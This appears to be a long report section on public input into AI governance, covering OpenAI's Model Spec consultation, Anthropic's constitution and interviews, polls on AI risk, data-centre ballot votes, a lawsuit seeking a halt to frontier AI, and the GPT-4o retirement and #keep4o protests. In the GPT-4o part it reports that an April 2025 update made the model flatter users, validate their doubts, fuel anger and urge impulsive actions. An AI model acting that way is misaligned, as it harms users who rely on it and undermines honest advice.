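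OpenAI explained in a later technical post that it drew the prompts from parts of the Spec that could plausibly be a matter of opinion, such as fairness and the presentation of opposing views. This was a sensible way to avoid questions with obvious answers, but it also meant that OpenAI decided in advance which of its rules were open to debate. Participants could not object that the Spec left something out, or that OpenAI was selling a product it should not sell.

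The task also asked for personal preferences. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer and still think that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people should not flatter them. OpenAI acknowledged that participants judged answers in isolation, so they might approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. A ranking is good evidence of what people like to read, but people may judge a default differently because it applies to everyone.

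The Spec doesn't rank answers, so OpenAI gave it to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same four answers as the Spec would require. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, guessing would score 50%, so 80% is clearly better than chance. It would be close to the best any single ranking could do if two participants chosen at random agreed 75% of the time, but a poor result if they agreed 95% of the time. The average could also be 80% even if a minority mostly disagreed with the model, for example if nine-tenths of the participants agreed with it 85% of the time and the other tenth only 35% of the time.

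OpenAI noted that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Where the Spec is vague, that training may have led the model to agree with the participants. The study therefore measured agreement between people and one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI said that another model might interpret it differently.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't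 read every response if there were many more participants.

OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it listed this among the study's limitations. Participants therefore could not say whether OpenAI had understood them, and they never approved the changes that their views supposedly justified. Asking them would have taken few resources compared with the rest of the study.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. The company distinguished clarifications of the Spec's existing principles from changes to those principles, and said that proposals to change rules higher in its hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The public therefore had the least influence over the most important rules. That is a reasonable safeguard if those rules prevent disasters, because a thousand people's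 rankings of chatbot answers are not enough reason to repeal them. But it also limits what such a consultation can legitimize.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes one adopted change. The Model Spec already allowed persuasive political content that did not manipulate particular people or groups. The new wording specified that such content must be for a broad audience and that the rule applies to any politician, party or campaign. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also highlights the new guidelines on political content.

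Many participants wanted to allow political content tailored to individuals. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

OpenAI was probably right about tailored political content. A participant who asks for a persuasive message sees the benefit of getting one, while the harm from millions of such messages falls on a whole electorate. Individual rankings are bad at detecting such diffuse risks, as OpenAI itself said. But a company could use the same argument to reject any result it disliked by citing risks that participants had not considered. Outsiders could have tested the argument if OpenAI had described the risk to the participants and asked them to rank the answers again.

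OpenAI said that a key goal was to make its way of shaping model behaviour more legitimate. It acknowledged that a process with many automated parts might not achieve this, because people find such parts hard to interpret. This difficulty is real but seems secondary, because OpenAI would still have chosen the questions and made the decisions even if a person had read every response and explained every step.

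### What later revisions did with public input

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which accompanied the February 2025 version, OpenAI described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it hoped to hear from many more. The August study involved about as many people as the pilots. That same month, protests from users attached to GPT-4o led OpenAI to restore the model within days of removing it, a faster change than any of its consultations has produced.

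In March 2026 OpenAI said that it regularly revises the Spec in response to public feedback, problems that staff find in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities. It also said that the Spec usually describes how it wants models to behave no more than about three months ahead. A careful consultation takes longer than that. The prompts in the August 2025 study came from the February version, so participants were commenting on rules that OpenAI was already revising for other reasons. Public input would be more likely to matter on questions that last for years, such as whether a chatbot should encourage emotional attachment.

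OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. This question improved on those in the 2025 study in one respect, since anyone could answer it and criticize the whole document. But the text was already finished when OpenAI asked, and an open invitation mostly attracts people who already follow OpenAI closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

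According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and those developers. In this division of authority, the wider public's only role is to give feedback.

The revision also made public consultation on style less necessary. It retired most of the detailed style rules, and a model should now adapt to each user's preferences. If users can each have the style they want, the public doesn't need to vote on one. This works well for matters that concern only the user, such as whether answers are chatty or brief. It is less convincing for matters such as emotional warmth, where a user's preference may come partly from dependence and families bear some of the consequences.

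Anthropic's largest recent consultation was a set of interviews in December 2025, when it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. About 81,000 people took part within a week. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that they came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages, a far wider range than an English-reading sample of 1,000. Open conversation also let people raise matters that a ranking task would have excluded. One respondent, for example, said that an employer had laid them off to replace them with AI. But Anthropic invited only its own users, so people who avoid AI or cannot get it could not take part.

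The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) uses the interviews to illustrate AI's benefits, with stories about a lawyer who began reading *Hamlet* and a worker who had time to cook with their mother. These stories are presumably true, and the original feature also covers fears. But the interviews did not ask anyone to decide anything, so the company could choose afterwards which answers to emphasize.

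Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a detailed account of the company's vision for the model and the reasons behind it. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", and several Claude models, as contributors. Outside advisers can greatly improve such a document, but they contribute as individuals whom the company has reason to consult, whereas in the 2023 experiment a thousand strangers could propose principles and vote down one another's.

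### How much power each exercise gave away

In 2024, Aviv Ovadya, who works on democratic innovation in technology, and several colleagues proposed the Democracy Levels framework for comparing such exercises. It ranks decisions by how much authority an organization hands over to a democratic process, from none at level 0 to full control at level 5. It assesses the quality of the process separately, since an organization can ignore an excellent discussion or be bound by a badly run vote.

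| Level | What the public process does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone | Most decisions about AI products |
| 1 | Informs the company's decision | OpenAI's 2025 study and Meta's forums |
| 2 | Writes the decision, which the company may refuse | Anthropic's experimental public constitution |
| 3 | Makes the decision | Facebook's votes, if turnout had passed 30% |
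| 4 | Also chooses when to decide, and about what | Facebook's votes in part, since comments could trigger one |
| 5 | Also controls the rules of the process | None |

Anthropic's experiment reaches level 2 for the model the company trained for research, but only level 1 for the Claude models it released. OpenAI's grants are hard to place because most of the teams were testing methods and had no decision to inform. The same difficulty applies to the 81,000 interviews.

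Facebook's scheme ranks highest by its written rules but had the least effect in practice. Its users could trigger a vote and, in principle, bind the company, but they did not control the turnout rule or whether the votes continued. A company that keeps control of level 5 can repeal a level 3 promise when keeping it becomes burdensome.

The level should rise only as the process improves. If OpenAI had been bound by the results of its 2025 study, a thousand English readers would have had authority over hundreds of millions of users they did not represent, and OpenAI would have had to allow tailored political persuasion. It would be reasonable to let a representative group that had heard evidence decide how a chatbot discusses religion. But governments should decide whether to risk a catastrophe, whatever level a company's own process reaches.

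### Market research or a first step

Critics compare these consultations to market research. A company redesigning a car also recruits a varied sample, shows people some options and records what they like, but it makes the decision itself, and this process isn't usually considered democratic. In 1969 the American planning expert Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder and placed consultation in the middle, among the forms she called tokenism. She argued that people who are heard but have no power cannot ensure that anyone acts on their views.

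The record gives this criticism some support. Facebook followed its users' votes only when they agreed with the company. The best-documented change from OpenAI's 2025 study clarified an existing rule. OpenAI also turned down two popular requests, one that it was willing in principle to grant and one that it judged too risky. There is no clear case of a consultation leading a developer to do something important that it had not wanted to do. These cases don't rule out such an effect, since a company may quietly drop a plan after hearing what people think.

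The comparison with market research is unfair in one respect. OpenAI released its survey data for other researchers to use and said which popular requests it refused and why, which a car maker doesn't do. Anthropic published its method and both constitutions. Critics can examine this material, and most of the objections to the 2025 study start from limitations that OpenAI itself reported.

Defenders also say that early consultation is better than none. Nobody knew in 2022 whether a thousand strangers could write usable principles for an AI model, or whether the model would work. Anthropic's experiment showed that both were possible, and a government or an independent assembly could now use the same technique. Developers also catch mistakes by consulting people. A chatbot that responds better to hints of suicide is worth having even if the consultation that led to it gave no one any authority.

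This defence is sound as long as companies claim no more than that. But a modest consultation could take the place of something stronger. Legislators may be less inclined to regulate chatbots if they hear that the public has already approved 80% of the rules. OpenAI's study did not find that, but it is easy to misremember it that way. It is hard to tell how often this happens. OpenAI has supported some legislation while running its consultations, so a company can do both.

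Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. By that standard, OpenAI's study was fairly transparent but only partly representative. It was hardly accountable, because no participant or outsider could do anything about a decision they thought wrong. Adding participants would make the study more representative but not more accountable. Landemore proposes a global assembly that would be independent of both developers and national governments.

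### A right to contest decisions

Another remedy is to let people challenge a developer's decisions after the fact. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued in the 1990s that power can be legitimate without people's consent, as long as they can contest its use effectively. Citizens do not approve every planning decision, for example, but they can appeal to someone other than the planner.

This suits small groups better than a survey or a vote does. A dependent user who would be one of a thousand participants, or not included at all, could bring a case alone. She would have to show that the company had overlooked a serious loss, broken an assurance or misjudged the evidence, but not that most people agreed with her. If she succeeded, an independent body could make the company decide again.

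Meta has created something similar for social media, an Oversight Board that has heard appeals since 2020 against decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations on wider policy, but it may reject them. In January 2025 Meta announced policy changes, including the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure.

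An AI developer that copied this arrangement would accept binding appeals on the smallest matters, such as whether a chatbot should have refused a particular request, while keeping control of defaults and releases. This would have some value for the person whose request was refused. To answer the charge that the process is market research, appeals would have to cover the policies themselves, and the company should not choose the judges or be able to abolish the body when it loses. Facebook's last vote shows the risk of leaving a company with the power to abolish the process. A law could provide both protections, but the process would then get its authority from the legislature.

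Companies would have some fair objections. Appeals are slow, and a company that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot wait months to fix it. The solution is to let safety measures take effect at once and hear any challenge afterwards, but to delay changes that remove a protection until the appeal is decided. Well-organized groups would also bring more cases than others, as they do in planning law. Users angry about a change in a chatbot's tone could flood the body with appeals, so it would need to select the cases that raise new issues.

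People exposed to a diffuse risk would have more trouble using the right. The retired man in the fraud example can't contest the release of a model he has never heard of, and by the time he has a complaint, the money is gone. Someone else must be able to act for him, such as a consumer organization or a public official with access to the company's safety tests. For a risk that could kill everyone, the challenge would have to come before the release, and the company would have to disclose enough about the model for outsiders to know there was something to challenge.

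## What polls, ballots and lawsuits show about public concern over AI risk

Developers have mostly consulted people about how a chatbot should behave. American pollsters have asked how fast AI should advance and how much its safety matters, and in 2026 they found that large majorities favoured caution.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of American adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. The university polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Given four options on the pace of development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety,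 and 47% wanted companies to slow down. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in almost the same week, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. A Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites found 57% in favour of immediate federal regulation and 63% in favour of pausing both AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Because the proposed pause included data centres, someone worried only about electricity bills had a reason to support it.

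In the summer of 2025, 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed already favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). So these majorities aren't just a reaction to the security incidents of 2026.

Sam Altman thinks the world should accept some bad things, such as hacks and scams, in exchange for AI's benefits. Both examples involve people misusing AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about misuse than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents. Respondents might still accept Altman's trade, since Quinnipiac didn't ask them to weigh misuse against AI's benefits. But a developer can't assume that the public fears only catastrophic risks.

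All these polls sampled only Americans. In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea. A developer that relied on American polls would therefore be relying on the views of one of the most worried publics in the survey.

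### What people agree to when they answer a poll

Respondents give up nothing by agreeing. In its question on safety standards, Quinnipiac mentioned a slowdown but not how long it would last or what respondents would lose. Anyone who agreed counts towards the 86%, whether they imagined a delay of a month or ten years.

Some polls do include a trade-off. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development of AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). The polling firm Change Research gave 2,702 registered voters a similar choice in April 2026. A majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

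These forced choices matter because people tend to want both when they don't have to choose. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Gallup likewise found that Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed, although 79% wanted their country to have the most advanced AI.

Support for caution seems to hold both when people hear a counterargument and when their country could lose its lead in AI. The University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals to regulate AI, even though Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation. A personal loss is different, because few people would notice if their country lost its lead, but most would notice a higher bill or the loss of a service they use. Experiments on preference strength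 are designed to measure what people would give up.

Small changes in a poll question's wording can reverse the result. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite. But when the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about AI in science and technology, 45% agreed that it would make life better for the average person and 35% that it would make life worse. The same person could hold both views, since they may like AI in a laboratory and dislike it at work. A developer could cite the second poll as evidence of public support, and its critics could cite the first as evidence of public concern.

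The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, tested the effect of wording in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, described in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). A majority supported oversight under all eight wordings, but support ranged from 59% to 78%, so the size of the majority depended partly on the wording the pollster chose.

Opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, depends much more on the question asked. Gallup found in May 2026 that 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48% strongly opposed one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Two months later, Axios (2026) reported a poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI labs, in which 38% would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose it.

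Opposition also weakens when people can choose conditions instead of a ban. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered safeguards. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans also weakened if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and limit local harm. Many opponents apparently object to the terms on which companies build, and a yes-or-no question can't show this.

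**Opinions formed on the spot.** People often answer questions they have never thought about. When George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, about a third gave an opinion. Some answers to polls about data centres may also be formed on the spot. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people claimed to know a lot about data centres, and *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that many were unsure about them or unfamiliar with them.

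Most people probably know enough about AI to have a real opinion on whether they trust the companies that build it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. Far fewer people could say what an independent safety standard should test, so public support for one is better evidence of distrust in the companies than of demand for a particular rule.

People can want something regulated and still care more about other issues. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 40% called AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% very urgent. But when the Associated Press asked voters that November for the most important issue facing the country, about 4 in 10 named the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI, immigration and health care, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of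 democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

Priorities vary between countries too. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked adults in 107 countries about their country's biggest problem, and the economy came first overall. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Americans most often named politics, which ranked first in only eight other countries. A person who worries mainly about finding work may have as much at stake in an AI catastrophe as anyone else, but is less likely to campaign about it.

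**Who should decide.** Although people agree on caution, Balara's December poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI. In the May poll, Fox News (2026) found that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently and independents were evenly split.

A poll can therefore refute a developer's claim that the public supports moving as fast as possible. It is much weaker evidence of support for any particular alternative. A company that slowed down by 10% and adopted a standard it had written itself could say it had followed the polls, and so could a government that banned large models for a decade.

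### The data centre ballots

On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, by CNBC's count. Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to the Bloomberg headline in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that Granville, Piqua and several other towns banned data centres outright, while Sunbury and three others banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power. These voters turned down the jobs, investment and property tax revenue that data centres can bring. The Sunbury measure threatened a $2 billion project Amazon had planned there, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit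 Data Center Growth* (2026).

Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. The places that voted also weren't a random sample of American towns. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) distinguishes measures that citizens placed on the ballot from those that a governing body placed there. Both groups are more likely to act where a project is already unpopular. The results probably still reflect wider opinion, because CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their community.

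It is less clear whether the votes reflect concern about AI risk. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% of respondents in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll opposed a local data centre, and of those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. A vote against a data centre doesn't show the voter's reason, but worry about electricity costs or water use seems to be far more common than fear of human extinction.

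The measures covered 38 jurisdictions, and registered adult citizens who lived in each one could vote. Because the measures shared a ballot with congressional elections, they reached many people who would never have attended a planning meeting. Participation was much better than in Facebook's votes on its terms of use, in which fewer than one user in a hundred took part.

The boundary still excluded people with a stake. Residents just outside it might hear the same cooling fans or use the same water. Ohio's electricity comes through a grid that covers all or part of 13 states, so a large data centre in Sunbury could affect bills in Pennsylvania. Children and foreign residents couldn't vote, nor could construction workers from other towns who had hoped for jobs. If Amazon builds somewhere else, the people there may not get a vote.

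People who use the AI that runs in a data centre, or whom a dangerous model might harm, had no vote unless they lived nearby. This seems reasonable for noise and water, since an occasional user in Brazil gains very little from building in Ohio instead of Texas. But if enough towns refused data centres, they would affect the pace of AI for everyone, even though no one had voted on that question. Opponents of AI might welcome the slowdown, but the richest towns could refuse most easily, while poorer ones accepted the buildings for the tax revenue.

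### The Public Citizen lawsuit

Groups can sue over AI risk without showing that most of the public agrees with them. On 12 November 2026, the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

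Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's main unfair competition law on behalf of the general public, even if they had suffered no harm themselves. That year, after lawyers had used the law to press small businesses into settlements, voters passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's attorney general and some local prosecutors can still sue without showing such a loss.

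This rule makes it hard to sue over a risk that is spread across the public. Families who have sued over harm to chatbot users can name the person who suffered, but nobody has lost money or property in a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The California Supreme Court gave nonprofits one way around this problem in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. It held that an organization can sue if it has spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission, not counting money spent on the lawsuit itself. A group that had already diverted staff to work on AI dangers might qualify, but its legal injury would be the strain on its budget, even though its real complaint is about a danger to everyone.

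Federal courts are stricter about risk. They require a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and they generally turn away plaintiffs whose grievance the whole public shares equally. These limits are reasonable, because without them judges would decide every political dispute that someone brought. But they also mean that the more widely a developer spreads a risk, the harder it can be for any one person to challenge it.

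Nobody elected Public Citizen to speak for the public, but it can point to polls. In an April memo, Public Citizen (2026) cited a finding that 77% of voters want government to do more to regulate AI. A halt goes further than regulation, and only 30% of people in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. More preferred a slowdown. The Wall Street Journal poll gives the nonprofits stronger support, with 63% in favour of a pause, though that question also covered data centres.

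In one way a lawsuit is more useful than a poll, because the judge must decide whether the companies broke the law and give reasons, rather than count opinions. If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about risks that no poll respondent could know about. A ruling, unlike a poll, could also bind the companies. The nonprofits' lack of a mandate matters less when they claim that the companies acted unlawfully than when they claim that the public wants the companies to stop.

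### Weak concern or shared risk

Most Americans say they are concerned about AI risk, but few do much about it. One explanation is that the concern is weak, so people tell pollsters they worry about human survival but vote based on grocery prices. The other is that the risk is shared. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to pursue a common interest because each member would bear the full burden of acting and receive only a tiny part of the benefit. Someone who spent every weekend campaigning for safer AI would barely change her own chance of surviving a catastrophe, and she would benefit from other people's campaigning even if she did none herself.

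The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March 2026, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Because a data centre has an address and needs a permit, residents know whom to oppose and can win, but they have no hearing or ballot where they can oppose a model's release. On Olson's account, this difference is why people worried about both would act only against data centres. This rough comparison can't rule out that they simply care more about their electricity bills.

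Party politics gives people little chance to act on the concern either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in the spring of 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, with unusually little difference between the parties. In the Associated Press and NORC poll that autumn, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A voter who cares a great deal about AI risk but sees no difference between the parties on it will sensibly vote on the economy instead. AI's low ranking among election issues is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it appears.

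The concern is also stronger in some people than in others. The 38% who were very concerned about human survival would amount to roughly 100 million American adults. Some of them surely gave an easy answer to an alarming question, but even if nine in ten did, about ten million people would still be very concerned.

Most people's concern about AI risk seems real but moderate, though a large minority probably feels it strongly. It looks diffuse mainly because the risk is shared and people have few ways to act on it, and partly because they give it low priority. A binding vote on the pace of AI would be a better test of how strongly people feel, because they would have something to gain by taking part.

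## What is known about users who depend on a chatbot

Most of the evidence about dependent users comes from OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users treated as a friend, therapist or colleague.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users found it warm and agreeable, sometimes too agreeable. An update in April 2025 made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

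On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days Sam Altman said paying users could have the model back and that OpenAI would watch how many of them used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). People on the free version did not get it back.

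Even subscribers did not always get the model they selected. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. In October users flooded a live Q&A with questions about GPT-4o, and Altman promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now (To Vima, *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, carrying a Wall Street Journal report).

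On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that users could now adjust the warmth of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on internal meetings told the Journal that OpenAI was also retiring the model because officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

The #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking public promises and failing to give the "plenty of notice" it had offered (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). More than 20,000 people signed petitions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule anyway, but business, enterprise and education customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That gave organizations seven more weeks than individuals. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) was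 still asking OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or sell access to it as an extra.

Wu found that people posted most around the February retirement, so the failed protest was bigger than the earlier successful one. OpenAI was evidently responding to more than the number of posts. By February it had replacements it considered good enough, and it was facing more lawsuits.

### How many people are 0.1%?

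OpenAI did not say how many people its 0.1% represented. Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* applied it to more than 800 million weekly users and got roughly 800,000 people, while Quiroz-Gutierrez used an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000.

OpenAI's figure was a daily one, presumably a share of the people who used ChatGPT that day, so applying it to weekly users gives the right answer only if they all use ChatGPT every day. The other calculation's figure of 100 million daily users is too low. If 800 million people use ChatGPT at least once a week, an average day must have at least a seventh of them, or about 114 million.

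The number of people therefore depends on how often the average weekly user opens ChatGPT. The last column of the table compares that number with the number of ChatGPT subscribers. There were about 20 million subscribers in November 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4o's companion users may have saved it from retirement* (2025), which is a summary of a podcast and only a rough guide.

| Days a week the average user opens ChatGPT | Daily users | 0.1% of daily users | As a share of subscribers |
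|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 million | 114,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 343 million | 343,000 | 1.7% |
| 7 | 800 million | 800,000 | 4% |

The comparison with subscribers matters because only they could choose GPT-4o. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for each new chat. If there were 20 million subscribers, about one weekly user in 40 had the option. OpenAI divided the number of people who chose GPT-4o by the number of all users, most of whom couldn't choose it, and cited the small result as a reason to retire the model. In a stake-weighted vote, 4% of subscribers would need an average stake 24 times that of other subscribers to equal their combined weight, while 0.1% of users would need one 999 times that of other users.

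A daily count also misses people who use the model only on other days. Someone who talked to GPT-4o only on Sundays would be counted one day in seven, so more people used it in a week than on any one day.

None of these numbers is a count of dependent users. Some subscribers surely picked GPT-4o because they liked its prose and would have switched without much trouble. Some people who depended on it used the free version and lost access in August, so the January figure doesn't include them.

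### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest by collecting the English-language posts on X that used the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of dependence or attachment it expressed, if any.

About 13% of the posts showed practical dependence, 27% showed emotional attachment and 6.3% showed both. One person who ran a creative business described the model as a partner and its sudden loss as a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot and felt that a newer model using that name was somebody else.

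The 13% that Lai counts under practical dependence includes 143 posts that expressed feeling valued and understood, and only 55 (3.7%) about productivity. The protest was mostly about users' relationship with GPT-4o, at least in its first week.

Lai also looked at how people described losing the choice of model. Of the posts that mentioned this loss, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that didn't mention it. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced", the share was 52%. That group is very small, and people who write "forced" may already be inclined to think in terms of rights. Still, the result fits Lai's view that the way a company makes a change can matter to users as much as the change itself.

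Wu's study, from August 2026, is much larger. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 57,419 were clear enough to classify. Wu had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sort them by theme:

- 15.3% were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.
- 14.9% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o.
- 9.7% were about user rights and the governance of AI.
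- 2.3% were about alternatives to the model.
- 22.8% had no theme that Wu could assign consistently, and the rest fell under other headings.

Rights look more important in the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Of these 22,879 posts, 29% appealed to users' rights or fair treatment, and 37% appealed to trust and emotional continuity.

Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 42% called for continued access to the model and 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. Only 12% called for a fair transition, such as more notice or an adequate replacement, and 1% called for compensation or some other remedy. It is unsurprising that far more posts called for keeping the model than for a fair transition, because they used a hashtag that means "keep 4o".

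Wu's percentages are provisional. So far Wu has checked only the classification of reasons, by comparing how five AI models and one human reader classified 200 posts. Their agreement was mostly moderate to good. The 9.7% for rights and governance comes from the classification of themes, which Wu has yet to check. The #Keep4o Community cited a count of exactly 61,846 posts in May, three months before Wu's paper, so the campaign and the study apparently share a source of data. That is a reason to want an independent check, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

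Both studies also count posts rather than people. In Lai's sample, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and in Wu's, the average account wrote almost ten posts. Even if each of Wu's 6,270 accounts belonged to a different GPT-4o user, those users would be only about 1% to 5% of the people who chose the model on a typical day.

### Whether the newer models were colder

Many protesters complained that GPT-4o's successors lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about problems such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They ran each conversation five times with each of three models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated system scored each of the 2,100 responses from 1 to 10.

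| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis but somewhat more likely to give advice best left to a professional. In a conversation with a distressed 17-year-old, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman consider this result the most critical for safety.

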